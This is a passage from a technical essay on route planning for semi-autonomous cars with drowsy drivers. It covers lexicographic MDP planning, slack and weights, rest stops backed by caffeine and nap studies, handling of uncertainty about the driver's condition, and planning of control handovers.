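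They can also account for a possible change in the driver's condition during the journey, which the conditional ranking doesn't do. Suppose the driver is alert at the start but has a 50% chance of being tired by the time the manual driving begins. The planner can count each manual minute at the rate for the driver's condition in that minute, 0.5 when alert and 5 when tired. The average rate is 2.75, so the total is 110.75 for B and 77 for C, and the planner chooses C. The conditional ranking with three minutes of slack still gives B, because the driver is alert now and C takes too long. On the midnight journey, where the driver may be much sleepier by the exit, counting each minute this way gives a better plan.

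Some routes can't be selected by changing the weights. For example, a route E that takes 50 minutes, 17 of them manual, beats B only if w is above 1 and beats C only if w is below about 0.56, so no weight selects it. A ranking with ten minutes of slack would select E for an alert driver. A driver who must be home within 50 minutes and wants as little manual driving as possible would also want E, but that driver is describing a limit on travel time.

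### Hard limits

A hard limit bounds one objective while the planner optimises another, as in "the fastest route with at most 10 manual minutes". Wray and colleagues acknowledge that planning models with such constraints may be more general than theirs.

Slack is also a limit, but it depends on which routes are available. If the best route home includes 60 manual minutes, a ranking with one minute of slack accepts routes with up to 61, even for a driver who can barely stay awake. The ranking always returns a route. A hard limit of 10 manual minutes would rule out every route home, which is the right result for that driver, and the planner would then have to offer a place to stop.

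A limit can also be too blunt, since 10.1 minutes of manual driving are not meaningfully worse than 10. A sensible design might set a hard limit on manual driving for very tired people and use weights to choose among the remaining routes.

### What a stop does for a tired driver

The 2015 model has no rest stops. Adding them requires an action that takes, say, 30 minutes and makes the driver less sleepy for a while. Because the benefit is limited and fades, the model needs more than the two states "tired" and "not tired". With only those two, a short nap would remove all tiredness, and the planner could then choose a route with any amount of manual driving.

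Combining caffeine with a nap gives some of the best results. In *Suppression of sleepiness in drivers* (1997), 12 sleepy people took a 30-minute break before a monotonous two-hour afternoon drive in a simulator. They had 34% as many driving incidents with 200 mg of caffeine as with a placebo, and 9% as many with caffeine and a short nap. Dozing helped even when they didn't properly fall asleep.

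Walking around doesn't seem to be a good substitute for a nap. *The effects of rest breaks on driver fatigue* (Smith, Watling and colleagues, 2012) compared a nap with an active break and found that the nap reduced sleepiness more, according to a summary from the Australasian College of Road Safety.

How much a nap helps also depends on the driver. Sagaspe, Taillard and colleagues (2007), in *Aging and nocturnal driving*, tested 24 people on a real French motorway between 2:00 and 3:30 a.m. Coffee with 200 mg of caffeine helped both the drivers in their early twenties and those in their forties. A 30-minute nap helped the younger group more, and the younger drivers also slept longer and more deeply. A planner should probably predict a smaller benefit from a nap for a 45-year-old driver than for a younger one.

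Less caffeine may be enough for drivers who aren't short of sleep. In *Effects of coffee on driving performance during prolonged simulated highway driving* (Mets, Baas and colleagues, 2012), 24 rested people took a 15-minute break after two hours of monotonous driving. Those who drank coffee with 80 mg of caffeine weaved less afterwards than those who drank decaf.

### How long the benefit lasts

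IOGP's *Managing driver sleepiness* (2019), guidance from the oil and gas producers' association, says caffeine and a nap give an hour or two of extra alertness, and advises walking around outside for ten minutes after waking. Earlier experiments cited in the 1997 study found that caffeine and a nap of under 15 minutes each worked for about an hour. The University of Iowa (2025) also reports temporary gains in a simulator study of 90 people, who had been awake for at least 16 hours and chose their own breaks during a three-hour night drive.

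In *Optimising the caffeine nap for counteracting driver sleepiness*, Filtness, Miller and colleagues (2026) found shorter-lasting effects in a more vulnerable group. Their 21 participants, whose average age was 59, were being treated for sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly collapses during sleep. After a night of about four hours' sleep, they drove for 30 minutes in a simulator, had coffee or a nap in the driver's seat, and drove for another 45 minutes.

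Sleepiness here is the driver's own KSS rating, averaged over the 15 minutes of driving before and after the break:

| Break | Average fall in KSS |
|---|---|
| One can of iced coffee (127.5 mg of caffeine) | 0.9 |
| Two cans (255 mg) | 1.4 |
| 15 minutes to nap | 0.9 |
| 30 minutes to nap | 0.8 |

Benefits often disappeared after 15 minutes of driving. Two cans followed by a 15-minute nap worked no better than two cans alone, although 95% of participants thought the combination had made them more awake. The participants napped without the breathing machines they use at night, which may partly explain the poor result. Loughborough University's *New advice for drivers with obstructive sleep apnoea on managing tiredness* now gives these drivers separate advice.

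The size of the fall in the score matters as much as how long it lasts. A driver who goes from 8 to 7 on this scale no longer needs effort to stay awake but is still sleepy, so the planner shouldn't label that driver "alert" and go back to prioritizing travel time.

On the midnight journey, the benefit of a nap at the start of the motorway may have worn off by the exit, 90 minutes later, whereas a nap at the last service area before the exit would help on the country road. The driver could also drink coffee while a Level 3 car is still driving, without lengthening the journey, though none of these experiments tested that.

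### A stop in the example

Suppose the driver stops for 30 minutes just before the manual part of C. The trip now takes 85 minutes, ten fewer than D. The strict ranking for tired drivers would still reject the stop, because driving in and out of the service area adds perhaps two manual minutes and the ranking doesn't account for how much better the driver handles the manual part after resting.

The planner can correct this by multiplying each manual minute by the chance that the driver is drowsy in it. If the chance is 60% without a stop and 30% after one (both invented), the comparison is:

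- C without a stop: 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 expected drowsy minutes at the wheel, in a 55-minute trip.
- C with a stop: 2 minutes, one on the way in and one on the way out, plus the 8 on the road. That makes 0.6 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.3 expected drowsy minutes, in an 85-minute trip.
- D: 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 expected drowsy minutes, in a 95-minute trip.

The stop beats D on both counts. Whether it beats C without a stop depends on whether 1.5 fewer drowsy minutes are worth half an hour, which again depends on the weight or slack chosen. The stop also adds a takeover at the slip road, before the nap, when the driver is sleepiest, which is one reason to keep counting takeovers separately.

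### How existing systems rank places to stop

Some recommenders give more weight to what drivers like than to what would help them sleep. *Rest Stop Recommendation System* (2022), a US patent application, describes one that learns from the driver's past trips. It decides when to suggest a stop based on whether the current driving resembles the driver's past tired driving, how long the driver usually goes between rests, and how low the fuel usually gets. The threshold for driving time is roughly the driver's average plus one standard deviation, so a driver who habitually drives too long gets a threshold that is too high. Someone who usually drives for four hours, give or take one, would have a threshold of about five hours.

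The system chooses a stop by ranking features, based on how often they appeared at the driver's earlier stops or on what the driver enters. In the application's example, fuel comes first, then a restaurant that serves Asian food, then the length of the detour. This ranking is also strict, so a distant station with fuel and the right restaurant would rate above a quiet car park two minutes ahead with neither. For a driver close to falling asleep, distance should come first, followed by whether the place is safe and quiet enough for a nap.

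*Artificial intelligence is trying to take drowsy drivers off our roads* (Oymagil, 2021) describes a system closer to this, from the navigation company TomTom and the software firm Affectiva. A camera estimates the driver's drowsiness, and the navigation suggests places to stop near the existing route. It also suggests how long to rest, based on how drowsy the driver appears and how far there is to go. Three hours into a six-hour journey, the driver should have a good rest, but with one hour left a short coffee might do. Oymagil works for TomTom and gives no test results. A coffee may well be enough for a rested driver with an hour to go, but the sleep-apnoea experiment suggests that it won't always be enough for someone who slept for four hours. The system can also suggest a hotel, which is the only one of these options that makes up for lost sleep.

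### Learning which ranking applies

A designer might rather infer the preferences from examples of good driving. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, tried part of this on a modified version of the 2015 problem, with a semi-autonomous taxi. The taxi should drop passengers off quickly, use autonomy-capable roads and avoid potholes. Speed comes first on ordinary city streets, staying on autonomy-capable roads comes first once the taxi is on one, and avoiding potholes comes first on potholed roads with a passenger aboard.

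The designers supply these three orderings, and the software uses ten trips by a simulated expert to infer which one applies where. At each point on a trip, it checks which orderings would have led to the expert's choice and picks the most probable. If two are equally probable, it picks the one the designers gave higher priority.

When the designers told the planner which ordering applied where, the taxi always reached its destination. When the planner had to infer it from the ten trips, the taxi arrived only 62.8% of the time, and results varied widely. An underwater robot and a warehouse robot did much better, at 97.2% and 96.4%. Rustagi and colleagues blame wrong guesses about which ordering applied, and expect more data to help. (Joining plans made under different orderings can also send a vehicle in circles, but that is a problem for the route computation.)

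"Driver tired" could be another such context. But the taxi's expert was a program with complete knowledge of the problem, and real drivers are less reliable to learn from. A planner that copied tired drivers who keep going would learn to keep going too. One choice can also fit several rules. A tired driver who takes C might have one minute of slack, a weight anywhere between 0.77 and 40, or a limit of ten manual minutes, and these rules would lead to different choices on the next trip.

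Rustagi and colleagues add that deciding which objective comes first is an ethical question as well as a technical one. The same is true of deciding who may overrule that order.

### Leaving some objectives unranked

A designer may have no good reason to rank takeovers above manual minutes, or the reverse. A route with one takeover and ten manual minutes isn't obviously better or worse than one with three takeovers and eight manual minutes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by treating two options as incomparable, and keeping both, when each is better on one objective and neither objective ranks above the other. Its method also ignores differences smaller than a tolerance set for each objective.

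They tested the method on a simulated car that learned to cross junctions without traffic lights. The full ranking was safety, then risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The looser version did not rank risk against lane keeping. In the heaviest traffic, the car succeeded in 64.2% of runs with the looser ranking and 63.7% with the full one, a negligible difference. A comparison system trained on a weighted sum succeeded in 43.4%. In medium traffic, the full ranking did somewhat better, at 67.9% against 63.0%.

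The tolerance made a bigger difference. In the heaviest traffic, doubling it cut the success rate with the full ranking from 63.7% to 45.5%. These results are about split-second driving, so they only indirectly support a looser ranking in a route planner, but they are another reason to test any slack before relying on it.

When several options remain, the simulated car picks one at random. That would be odd if two routes differed by 20 minutes, so a route planner could show the driver both instead.

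### Signs of a badly stated preference

A designer can catch many mistakes by running the planner on invented trips like the four routes and checking what it gives up. The easiest mistake to spot is giving up a great deal for almost no gain, as with D. Abouelazm and colleagues warn of the same fault when a strict ranking governs how a car moves, since the car may stand still to gain negligible clearance from other traffic.

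In a more extreme case, the car never arrives. If every route home ends with some manual driving and the driver is tired, a planner that puts minimizing manual minutes first can keep them at zero by circling on the motorway. Wray and colleagues add a tiny penalty for automated travel, but their model also gives less weight to later penalties, so delaying the exit reduces the penalty for the manual driving that follows. If the penalty for automated travel is too small, the car will keep circling.

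The designer can also test the planner by changing one input at a time. If only the driver's tiredness increases, the planner should never choose a route with more expected drowsy minutes at the wheel. Adding 30 seconds to one road should not add 40 minutes to the trip. If the planner still recommends setting off when the driver has been awake for 24 hours and every route includes an hour of country road, it needs a limit, or at least a place to sleep among its options.

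## Computing the route

A planner can list four routes and apply its rule to each, but a street map has far too many routes for that. A fixed route also can't include an instruction such as "take the lane if the driver is still alert at the junction, otherwise stay on the main road". The planner needs a policy that gives an action for every combination of place and driver condition. Wray and colleagues compute one with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice with uncertain outcomes. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards or penalties.

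### The driving model

A state in their model has four parts:

- the intersection the car has just left
- the intersection it has reached
- whether the driver is alert or tired
- whether the automation is on or off

The two intersections give the direction of travel, so a two-way street counts as two roads. Each action specifies the next road and, where that road allows automation, whether it is on or off. The car then always reaches the end of that road. The only uncertainty is the 0.1 chance, at each step, that an alert driver becomes tired.

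The planner still ranks time first when the driver is alert, with ten seconds of slack, and fatigue first when the driver is tired. The fatigue penalty is a tiny constant unless a tired person is driving manually. When the driver is alert, manual and automated driving therefore incur the same fatigue penalty, and neither the time penalty nor the fatigue penalty favors using the automation now. The fatigue penalty only discourages routes on which the driver might become tired later and still have manual driving ahead.

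### Lexicographic value iteration

Value iteration is a standard way to solve an MDP, which Richard Bellman published in 1957. It gives each state a value, the total penalty to expect between there and the destination if the car makes the best choices. The algorithm starts with every value at zero and improves them in repeated sweeps over the map. In each sweep, it calculates a score for every action *a* in every state *s*:

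Q(s, a) = penalty for the road + γ × expected value of the next state

The smallest score becomes the state's new value. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later penalties less weight. The values account for only the next road after one sweep and the next two roads after two. The algorithm stops when another sweep barely changes the values.

Wray and colleagues extend this to ranked objectives and call the result lexicographic value iteration (LVI):

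1. Run value iteration for the top-ranked objective.
2. In each state, keep only the actions whose score is within the slack of the best one.
3. Run value iteration for the next objective, choosing only among the actions that remain.
4. Do this for the alert states with one ranking and for the tired states with the other, holding one group's values fixed while updating the other group. Repeat until neither group changes.

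The last step is simple because, in the driving model, a tired driver never becomes alert again. A program can therefore solve the tired states first and then use those results to solve the alert states.

### A map with four intersections

Suppose a driver is at intersection A and there are two ways home, through B or through C.

| Road | Seconds | Can the car drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 40 | No |
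| B to home | 60 | No |
| A to C | 50 | Yes |
| C to home by the lane | 54 | No |
| C to home by the main road | 90 | Yes |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out the discount and the tiny constant, uses the same seconds for both penalties, and allows the full ten seconds of slack at each intersection.

The planner starts with the states in which the driver is tired. At C, the lane requires 54 seconds of tired manual driving and the main road requires none, so the planner picks the main road. At B there is only one option. At A, going through B requires 100 seconds of tired manual driving and going through C requires none. A tired driver therefore goes through C and along the main road, which takes 140 seconds with the automation on throughout.

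For an alert driver, the planner compares times first. At C, the main road is 36 seconds slower than the lane, which is more than the slack, so only the lane remains. At A, the way through B takes 100 seconds. The way through C takes 50 seconds to reach C and then either 54 or 90, depending on whether the driver has become tired:

50 + 0.9 × 54 + 0.1 × 90 = 107.6 seconds

That is 7.6 seconds slower, which is within the slack, so the planner keeps both roads out of A and compares them on fatigue. The route through B has a 10% chance of leaving a tired driver with 60 seconds of manual driving, so the expected time of tired manual driving is 6 seconds. The planner chooses the route through C, where the expected time is zero because a driver who has become tired by then stays on the main road.

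The choice between the lane and the main road can then wait until the car reaches C. A satnav that picked the fastest route at A would send the driver through B, where the automation can't help.

### Ten cities

Wray and colleagues tested LVI on street data from OpenStreetMap. They judged the Boston routes by eye, from arrows on a map of the streets north of Boston Common. They did not report how much longer the tired driver's trips were or how much manual driving the routes avoided, so the experiment is better evidence about computing time than about the benefit to drivers.

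The table gives the computing time in seconds for six of the ten cities, with a weighted sum for comparison.

| City | States | Weighted sum, processor | LVI, processor | LVI, graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99 | 433 | 30 |
| San Francisco | 2,016 | 4,236 | 4,686 | 159 |
| Los Angeles | 2,188 | 119 | 274 | 38 |
| Boston | 2,764 | 10,596 | 11,481 | 393 |
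| New York | 3,608 | 14,522 | 16,219 | 526 |

The ranking isn't the main obstacle. LVI took only 8% longer than the weighted method in Boston, though it took more than four times as long in Austin. The number of states doesn't explain the times well either. San Francisco had slightly fewer states than Los Angeles but took 17 times as long.

A graphics card helps because it can update many states at once. The paper reports a speedup of roughly 30 times, which is accurate for the three slowest maps. The speedup was only sevenfold for Los Angeles, and for Chicago the graphics card was slower than the processor.

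These maps are small. Boston's has 2,764 states, but each road appears in four, one for each combination of driver condition and automation setting, so the map covers only 691 one-way stretches of road. Even so, the calculation took more than three hours on the processor and six and a half minutes on the graphics card, and it has to be repeated for every new destination. The computer was a laptop from around 2014. A current one would be faster, but a driver won't wait long for a route. Once computed, the policy covers what to do if the driver becomes tired or misses a turn, but a closed road would require a new calculation.

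A long motorway trip could be easier to plan than a drive across central Boston. On the midnight journey, the decisions that matter are which exit to use and whether to stop first. A planner could treat only the exits and service areas as intersections. With fewer locations to represent, it could use more states to represent tiredness on a finer scale.

### Where the model is too simple

With a 0.1 chance at each intersection, the probability that an alert driver has become tired after *n* intersections is:

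1 − 0.9ⁿ

Because the model counts intersections instead of minutes, it biases the choice of route. If a motorway has three intersections and a parallel street has 12, the model gives the driver a 27% chance of becoming tired on the motorway and a 72% chance on the street. A real driver might be more likely to tire on the motorway because it is monotonous.

This is easy to correct by making the probability depend on how long each road takes to drive. If an alert driver has a 10% chance of becoming tired in half an hour, the chance on a road that takes 20 seconds is about 0.12%. A fatigue forecast could supply different rates for noon and 1 a.m.

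The model also assumes that the car has exact information about the driver's condition and that the automation never fails. Every handover in the model succeeds, so no state represents a driver who doesn't take over.

The proof that LVI settles on an answer may no longer apply once rest stops are added. It requires the values of one group of states to settle first and then stay fixed. That is easy to satisfy if tired drivers never recover, but if a nap can return a driver to the alert states, the values of each group depend on the other.

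Wray and colleagues also prove that the resulting plan is a Nash equilibrium. If one player chose all the actions for alert drivers and another chose all those for tired drivers, neither could do better by changing only its own choices, apart from using up the slack. This doesn't prove that the combined plan is the best available, because two players in an equilibrium can sometimes both do better by changing their choices together.

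### Dividing ten seconds among many choices

The small example allowed ten seconds of slack at each intersection. On a longer trip, a planner that did this could lose ten seconds at every choice and arrive minutes late. LVI therefore needs a smaller slack for each choice, η, that keeps the total loss within the trip's slack, δ. If every choice loses as much as it may, the discounted total is:

η + γη + γ²η + … = η ÷ (1 − γ)

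Setting this equal to δ gives the rule that Wray and colleagues use:

η = (1 − γ) × δ

The paper doesn't state its discount factor, γ. If γ were 0.99, ten seconds of slack for the trip would allow 0.1 seconds for each choice, so a trip with seven choices could use less than one second of slack. If γ were 0.999, each choice would get 0.01 seconds.

In the example, a slack of 0.1 seconds rules out the road to C, which is 7.6 seconds slower. The alert driver goes through B instead and faces 6 expected seconds of tired manual driving, even though the designer was willing to spend ten seconds to avoid it.

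Wray and colleagues describe the rule as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax in practice. But if a designer allows one second per choice, the guaranteed limit on the total loss at γ = 0.99 rises to 100 seconds.

The loss on the lower-ranked objective can be much larger than in this example. Once LVI has discarded an action for being slightly too slow, it ignores that action's effect on the other objective. If B led to a road with a fatigue penalty of 10,000, LVI would still choose B. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, a 2022 paper by Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, two of whom helped invent LVI, states that LVI's plans can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, citing a 2015 proof by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein.

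Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, make the same criticism and offer an exact method for trips with a fixed maximum number of steps. It works backwards from the last step and keeps only the actions that tie exactly for best on the higher-ranked objective. Discarding actions one state at a time is therefore sound when there is no slack. But two roads rarely take exactly the same time, so without slack the lower-ranked objective would almost never affect the route.

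Li and Sun developed their method to plan for bad outcomes instead of averages. A designer ranks the ways a trip can end, and the planner improves the outcome that the trip will match or beat with, say, 95% probability. This suits tired drivers because an average can hide a serious risk. The "6 expected seconds" through B come from a 10% chance of 60 seconds. At the 95% level, the planner would treat the route through B as one that ends with tired manual driving, and choose C.

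### One limit for the whole trip

Pineda and colleagues proposed to keep the slack in one piece by solving a series of constrained problems. For the alert driver at A, there are two:

1. Find the shortest expected time, which is 100 seconds.
2. Among all plans with an expected time of at most 110 seconds, find the one with the least tired manual driving.

The answer is the plan through C, which takes 107.6 seconds and involves no manual driving while tired. If there were a third objective, its optimization problem would limit each of the first two.

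Linear programming, a standard technique, can solve these problems. The unknowns are the expected number of times the car takes each action in each state. The car must leave each intersection as often as it arrives there, except at the start and the destination, and the expected time must stay within its limit.

Sometimes the best solution is random. Suppose the slack is only five seconds, and let *y* be the share of trips that go through C:

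expected time = 100 + 7.6y, which must be at most 105

expected tired manual driving = 6 × (1 − y)

The best choice is y = 0.66, which leaves about 2.1 expected seconds of tired manual driving. The best fixed plan, meaning one without a random choice, leaves 5.4 because it goes through C but uses the lane even if the driver has become tired. Miura and colleagues show that random plans can beat every fixed plan, and that LVI can't find them because it produces only fixed ones. Finding the best fixed plan is also much harder, and no known method for it stays fast on large maps.

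However, a random route is hard to defend to a driver, because on about one night in three the car would go through B purely by chance. The time limit also holds only on average, and most trips would go through C, where the expected time is above the limit. A designer who found this unacceptable could increase the slack to 7.6 seconds and always use C.

A car that recalculates its route at every intersection, as satnavs often do when traffic changes, would reset its ten seconds of slack each time. It therefore has to keep track of how much of the original slack it has already used.

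Miura and colleagues leave out the discount, which helps avoid plans in which the car never arrives. They prove that the best plan reaches the destination if some plan always does and if driving forever has an infinite cost on the top-ranked objective. The tiny penalty for automated travel meets the second condition because it adds up without limit if the car circles forever. A very small penalty could still allow an extremely long detour, so a designer also needs to limit total time.

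Their method uses one ranking throughout. A program could combine it with the 2015 rule by first computing a plan for the tired states, then keeping that plan fixed while setting a whole-trip limit for the alert driver. This again works only if tired drivers don't recover.

A weighted sum avoids dividing the slack. With a weight of *w* on each second of tired manual driving, the route through B has a total of 100 + 6*w* and the one through C has a total of 107.6. The planner picks the lower total, so it chooses C whenever *w* is above 1.27. This takes a single calculation and no random choice, which is a considerable advantage for a planner that has to run in a car, though the designer still has to choose *w*.

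### Searching only part of the map

Linear programming in its simple form includes every state on the map, even streets far from any useful route. Miura and colleagues use heuristic search to avoid this. The program starts with the states near the car and estimates the remaining cost from the edge of the explored area. It then extends the search only where the current best plan leads. If the estimates never exceed the true cost, the final plan is still optimal. For travel time, one such estimate would be the time needed to drive in a straight line to the destination at the highest legal speed.

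They tried this on a hybrid car that had to choose its route and decide when to run its petrol engine. The objectives, in order of priority, were travel time, energy and the number of engine switches. On a map of Amherst and Northampton in Massachusetts, with 34,777 states, linear programming took 195 seconds. Three versions of heuristic search took between 67 and 83 seconds and generated about 2,600 states. The searches skipped more than nine-tenths of the states but saved only about three-fifths of the time, because they had to solve a new linear program at each extension.

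The time saved depends on how much of the problem the program can ignore. On one simulated racetrack, where the initial estimates gave little guidance, the simplest search took 379 seconds and linear programming took 58. In a search-and-rescue problem with nearly 89 million states, linear programming solved no cases within an hour, while heuristic search solved most of them in minutes. Route planning is probably closer to the rescue problem, because most roads on a large map are irrelevant to any one trip.

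The same experiments suggest that LVI often does better than its theoretical worst case. On one racetrack, LVI failed to use its slack, but the lower-ranked costs were still close to the optimal ones. As the slack increased, however, its plans tended to change in sudden jumps, while the optimal plans shifted more gradually. None of these problems included a tired driver, so it is still unknown how much worse than optimal LVI's plans would be in that case.

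### When the car doesn't know whether the driver is tired

In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein drop the assumption that the car knows the driver's condition. They use a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the planner keeps a belief, here the probability that the driver is tired. A simulated monitor reports "attentive" or "tired" at each step and is right 75% of the time.

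Suppose the belief starts at 20%. By the next intersection, the chance of becoming tired has raised it to 28%. If the monitor then reports "tired", the new belief is:

(0.28 × 0.75) ÷ (0.28 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.25) = 54%

A second such report, one intersection later, raises the belief to 81%. If the first report had been "attentive", the belief would have fallen to 11%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it can make the planner overconfident, just as counting repeated alarms can.

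In this version, travel time always ranks first, whatever the driver's condition, and the planner uses the slack to favour automated driving. Even if the driver is almost certainly tired, the car can take only as long a detour as the slack allows. Wray and Zilberstein leave rankings that depend on the belief about the driver to later work. If the ranking switched when the probability of tiredness reached 50%, a single report from the monitor could change the route, which is another reason to weight manual driving by that probability.

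Uncertainty also makes the slack harder to guarantee. The belief can take any value from 0% to 100%, and the algorithm solves the problem only at selected values. The gap between these values reduces the slack that is safe to allow at each choice:

η = (1 − γ) × δ − (largest penalty − smallest penalty) ÷ (1 − γ) × gap

If the result is negative, the slack is zero. Suppose γ is 0.99, the slack for the trip is ten seconds, and the slowest road takes 60 seconds. The formula becomes 0.1 − 6,000 × gap. To leave any slack, the program would need about 60,000 evenly spaced beliefs about tiredness for each road and automation setting. The experiments used an average of five beliefs. Wray and Zilberstein use an approximation that permits more slack but removes the strict guarantee.

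The computing times are longer too. Planning on the Boston map, with 2,228 states, took 2,425 seconds (about 40 minutes) on the graphics card for a trip with an expected travel time of 109 seconds. Across the ten cities, the expected trips lasted between about one and three minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about journeys long enough for fatigue to build up.

### Plans that go in circles

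A car can also fail to arrive when it follows different rankings in different places. Suppose speed comes first on city streets and automated driving comes first on motorways. From street junction P, the fastest way home is to join the motorway at Q and leave at the next exit, which leads to a manual road. At Q, however, the car puts automated driving first, so it skips that exit and takes an automated ring road that leads home past P. At P, speed comes first again, so the car heads back to Q. Either ranking would get the car home if it applied everywhere, but switching between them keeps the car looping between P and Q.

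Rustagi and colleagues check for this after joining the plans. They give the destination a value of 1 and every other state 0, then pass the value backwards along the roads that the joined plan uses. Any state whose value stays at 0 cannot lead to the destination.

The program repairs the plan using a ranking of the contexts. It recalculates the actions for the lowest-ranked context involved in the conflict and keeps the actions for the higher-ranked ones. If that doesn't work, it also recalculates the actions for the next context up. In the example, if the motorway context ranks higher, the action at Q stays the same. Going from P to Q would then only lead back to P, so the program sends the car onwards along the ring road.

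The table shows their simulation results, averaged over 100 trials on each of five maps. The first number in each cell is the percentage of conflicts and the second is the percentage of trips that reached the destination.

| Method | Semi-autonomous taxi | Warehouse robot | Underwater robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 method, adapted to several contexts | 13.1 / 88.7 | 34.2 / 28.3 | 40.4 / 39.2 |
| Joined plans without repair | 6.7 / 95.2 | 34.2 / 83 | 19.8 / 88.4 |
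| Joined plans with repair | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

These are the favourable cases, because the programs knew which ranking applied where. Rustagi and colleagues adapted the 2015 method themselves for the comparison, and the method's original driving problem is less prone to this fault. In that problem, a driver who becomes tired never recovers, so the car changes ranking at most once and can't alternate between the two forever. If the problem included rest stops, the car could alternate forever if the plan for alert drivers led away from home and the plan for tired drivers led back to the same service area.

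The check finds only plans with no chance of arriving, so it can miss a plan that gets the car home only once the driver is tired. Such a plan would pass even if it kept the car circling for as long as the driver was alert. With a 0.1 chance of the driver becoming tired at each intersection, the car would pass ten intersections on average before it stopped circling.

The repair also recalculates with the same objectives, so it can't help if one ranking by itself puts endless automated laps above a short manual drive. Calculating the expected arrival time from every state, and rejecting any plan in which it exceeds a limit, would catch both faults.

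## Placing handovers along the route

The route models so far assume that the driver takes over whenever the plan requires it. Favouring autonomy-capable roads makes this assumption riskier, because the driver may be sleepier at the end of the automated stretch than at the start. On the midnight journey, the planner can change where and when the takeover happens, but it can't avoid one.

### Strong and weak systems

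In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) classifies systems by whether they can stay out of trouble until human help arrives. A system has reached a dead end if it can no longer achieve its goal, even with help. Otherwise it is in a live state. A Mars rover that stops and waits for instructions is in a live state as long as it can keep its battery charged.

A strong semi-autonomous system includes human actions in its plans and always stays in a live state, while a weak one may reach a dead end. The designer can assume the human will respond eventually, but not that the response will be quick or correct. A strong system therefore needs ways to gain time, such as waiting somewhere safe.

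Some systems leave humans out of their plans. A robot vacuum cleaner may not account for the possibility of a person carrying it upstairs, so it can't predict whether it will finish the job. A car that drives until its map runs out has the same limitation.

Whether a system is strong depends on how the designer assumes people will behave. If the designer assumes that every driver wakes within a minute, a car may count as strong and still strand a driver who sleeps longer.

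Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, apply the idea to cars with a narrower definition. A state is live if whoever is in control can act there. On the midnight journey, this gives:

| Situation | Live? |
|---|---|
| Level 3 car driving on the motorway, driver drowsy | Yes, the car can handle this road |
| Level 2 car steering on the motorway, driver drowsy | No, the car needs a driver who is watching |
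| Level 3 car still driving itself on the country road | No, the car can't handle this road |
| Drowsy driver steering on the country road | Yes in the 2016 model, but it shouldn't be |
| Car parked at a service area | Yes |

The fourth row shows a serious gap for tired drivers. The 2016 model treats the human as able to drive on every road, so handing control to someone who is nearly asleep counts as safe. A designer could fix this by removing the driver from the list of capable controllers when the forecast probability of drowsiness is too high.

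### A route plan and a takeover plan

A journey takes minutes or hours but a takeover takes seconds, so a single model that covered every second of both would be very large. In his doctoral dissertation, *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, Wray (2019) calculates that even the smallest of his ten city maps would need 387 times as many states, or about 76,000. The 2016 design therefore uses two models, one for the route and one for the takeover.

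In the route model, a state consists of an intersection and whoever is in control: the driver, the car, or nobody while the car waits at the roadside. An action specifies the next road and who should drive next. The planner minimizes travel time. If the car is still in control on a road it can't drive, it enters a failure state it can never leave, so the planner avoids this however much time it adds.

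The takeover model is a POMDP, because the car can't directly observe the driver's condition. It has these parts:

- **State:** the seconds remaining, the driver's condition, the last message and the time since that message.
- **Actions:** send a message, such as a blinking light or a continuous alarm, send nothing, or abort.
- **Observations:** readings from sensors such as a face or eye tracker.
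- **Outcomes:** the driver takes over, the car aborts and pulls over, or time runs out with the car still in control.

Each message carries a penalty, partly because it annoys the driver. Aborting early carries a large penalty, and running out of time carries the largest. The program can solve this model in advance for typical situations, such as a motorway bend or a quiet suburban road. It then simulates many takeovers and counts the outcomes. If 970 of 1,000 simulated takeovers succeed and 30 end in an abort, the route planner uses probabilities of 97% and 3%.

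### An example of a takeover

Suppose the car has time for two messages before it must abort. These are invented probabilities that the driver takes over after each one:

| Driver | After a chime | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80% | 90% |
| Drowsy | 30% | 60% |

If the car sounds a chime and then an alarm, an alert driver misses both with a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. A drowsy driver misses both with a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. If the driver has a 60% chance of being drowsy, the chance of an abort is:

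0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 28% = 17.6%

Starting with the alarm and repeating it cuts this to 10%, but it annoys alert drivers who would have responded to the chime. Using the chime first and then two alarms cuts it to 6.8%, but takes more time. A small detour can therefore be worthwhile if it gives a longer approach to the takeover point.

The driver's response is also evidence of whether they are drowsy. If the driver ignores the chime, the probability of drowsiness rises from 60% to 84%, which strengthens the case for using the alarm next.

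Wray's model starts every takeover by treating all driver conditions as equally likely. With two conditions, the chance of drowsiness would be 50% at both noon and 1:30 a.m., and the chime and alarm in the example would succeed 85% of the time at either hour. If the true chance of drowsiness were 5% at noon and 60% at night, the success rates would be about 97% and 82%. A fatigue forecast could replace the equal probabilities, and the route model could include the driver's condition, as the 2015 model does.

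"Success" here means only that the driver has taken control. A takeover counts as a success even if the drowsy driver then drifts out of the lane, so a planner also needs measurements of how well tired people drive after a takeover.

### What the guarantee depends on

Wray proves that the combined system is strong. Once time has run out, aborting carries no penalty, while any other action risks the failure penalty. The best takeover plan therefore always aborts at that point, so the car never continues by itself onto a road it can't drive.

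This guarantee holds only if the car can always stop safely, even in the last second of the takeover period. From 100 km/h, braking gently at 2 m/s² takes about 14 seconds and 193 metres. A real system has to subtract that time from the takeover period and check that there is somewhere safe to stop, because stopping in a live lane at night is unsafe even if it avoids the model's failure state.

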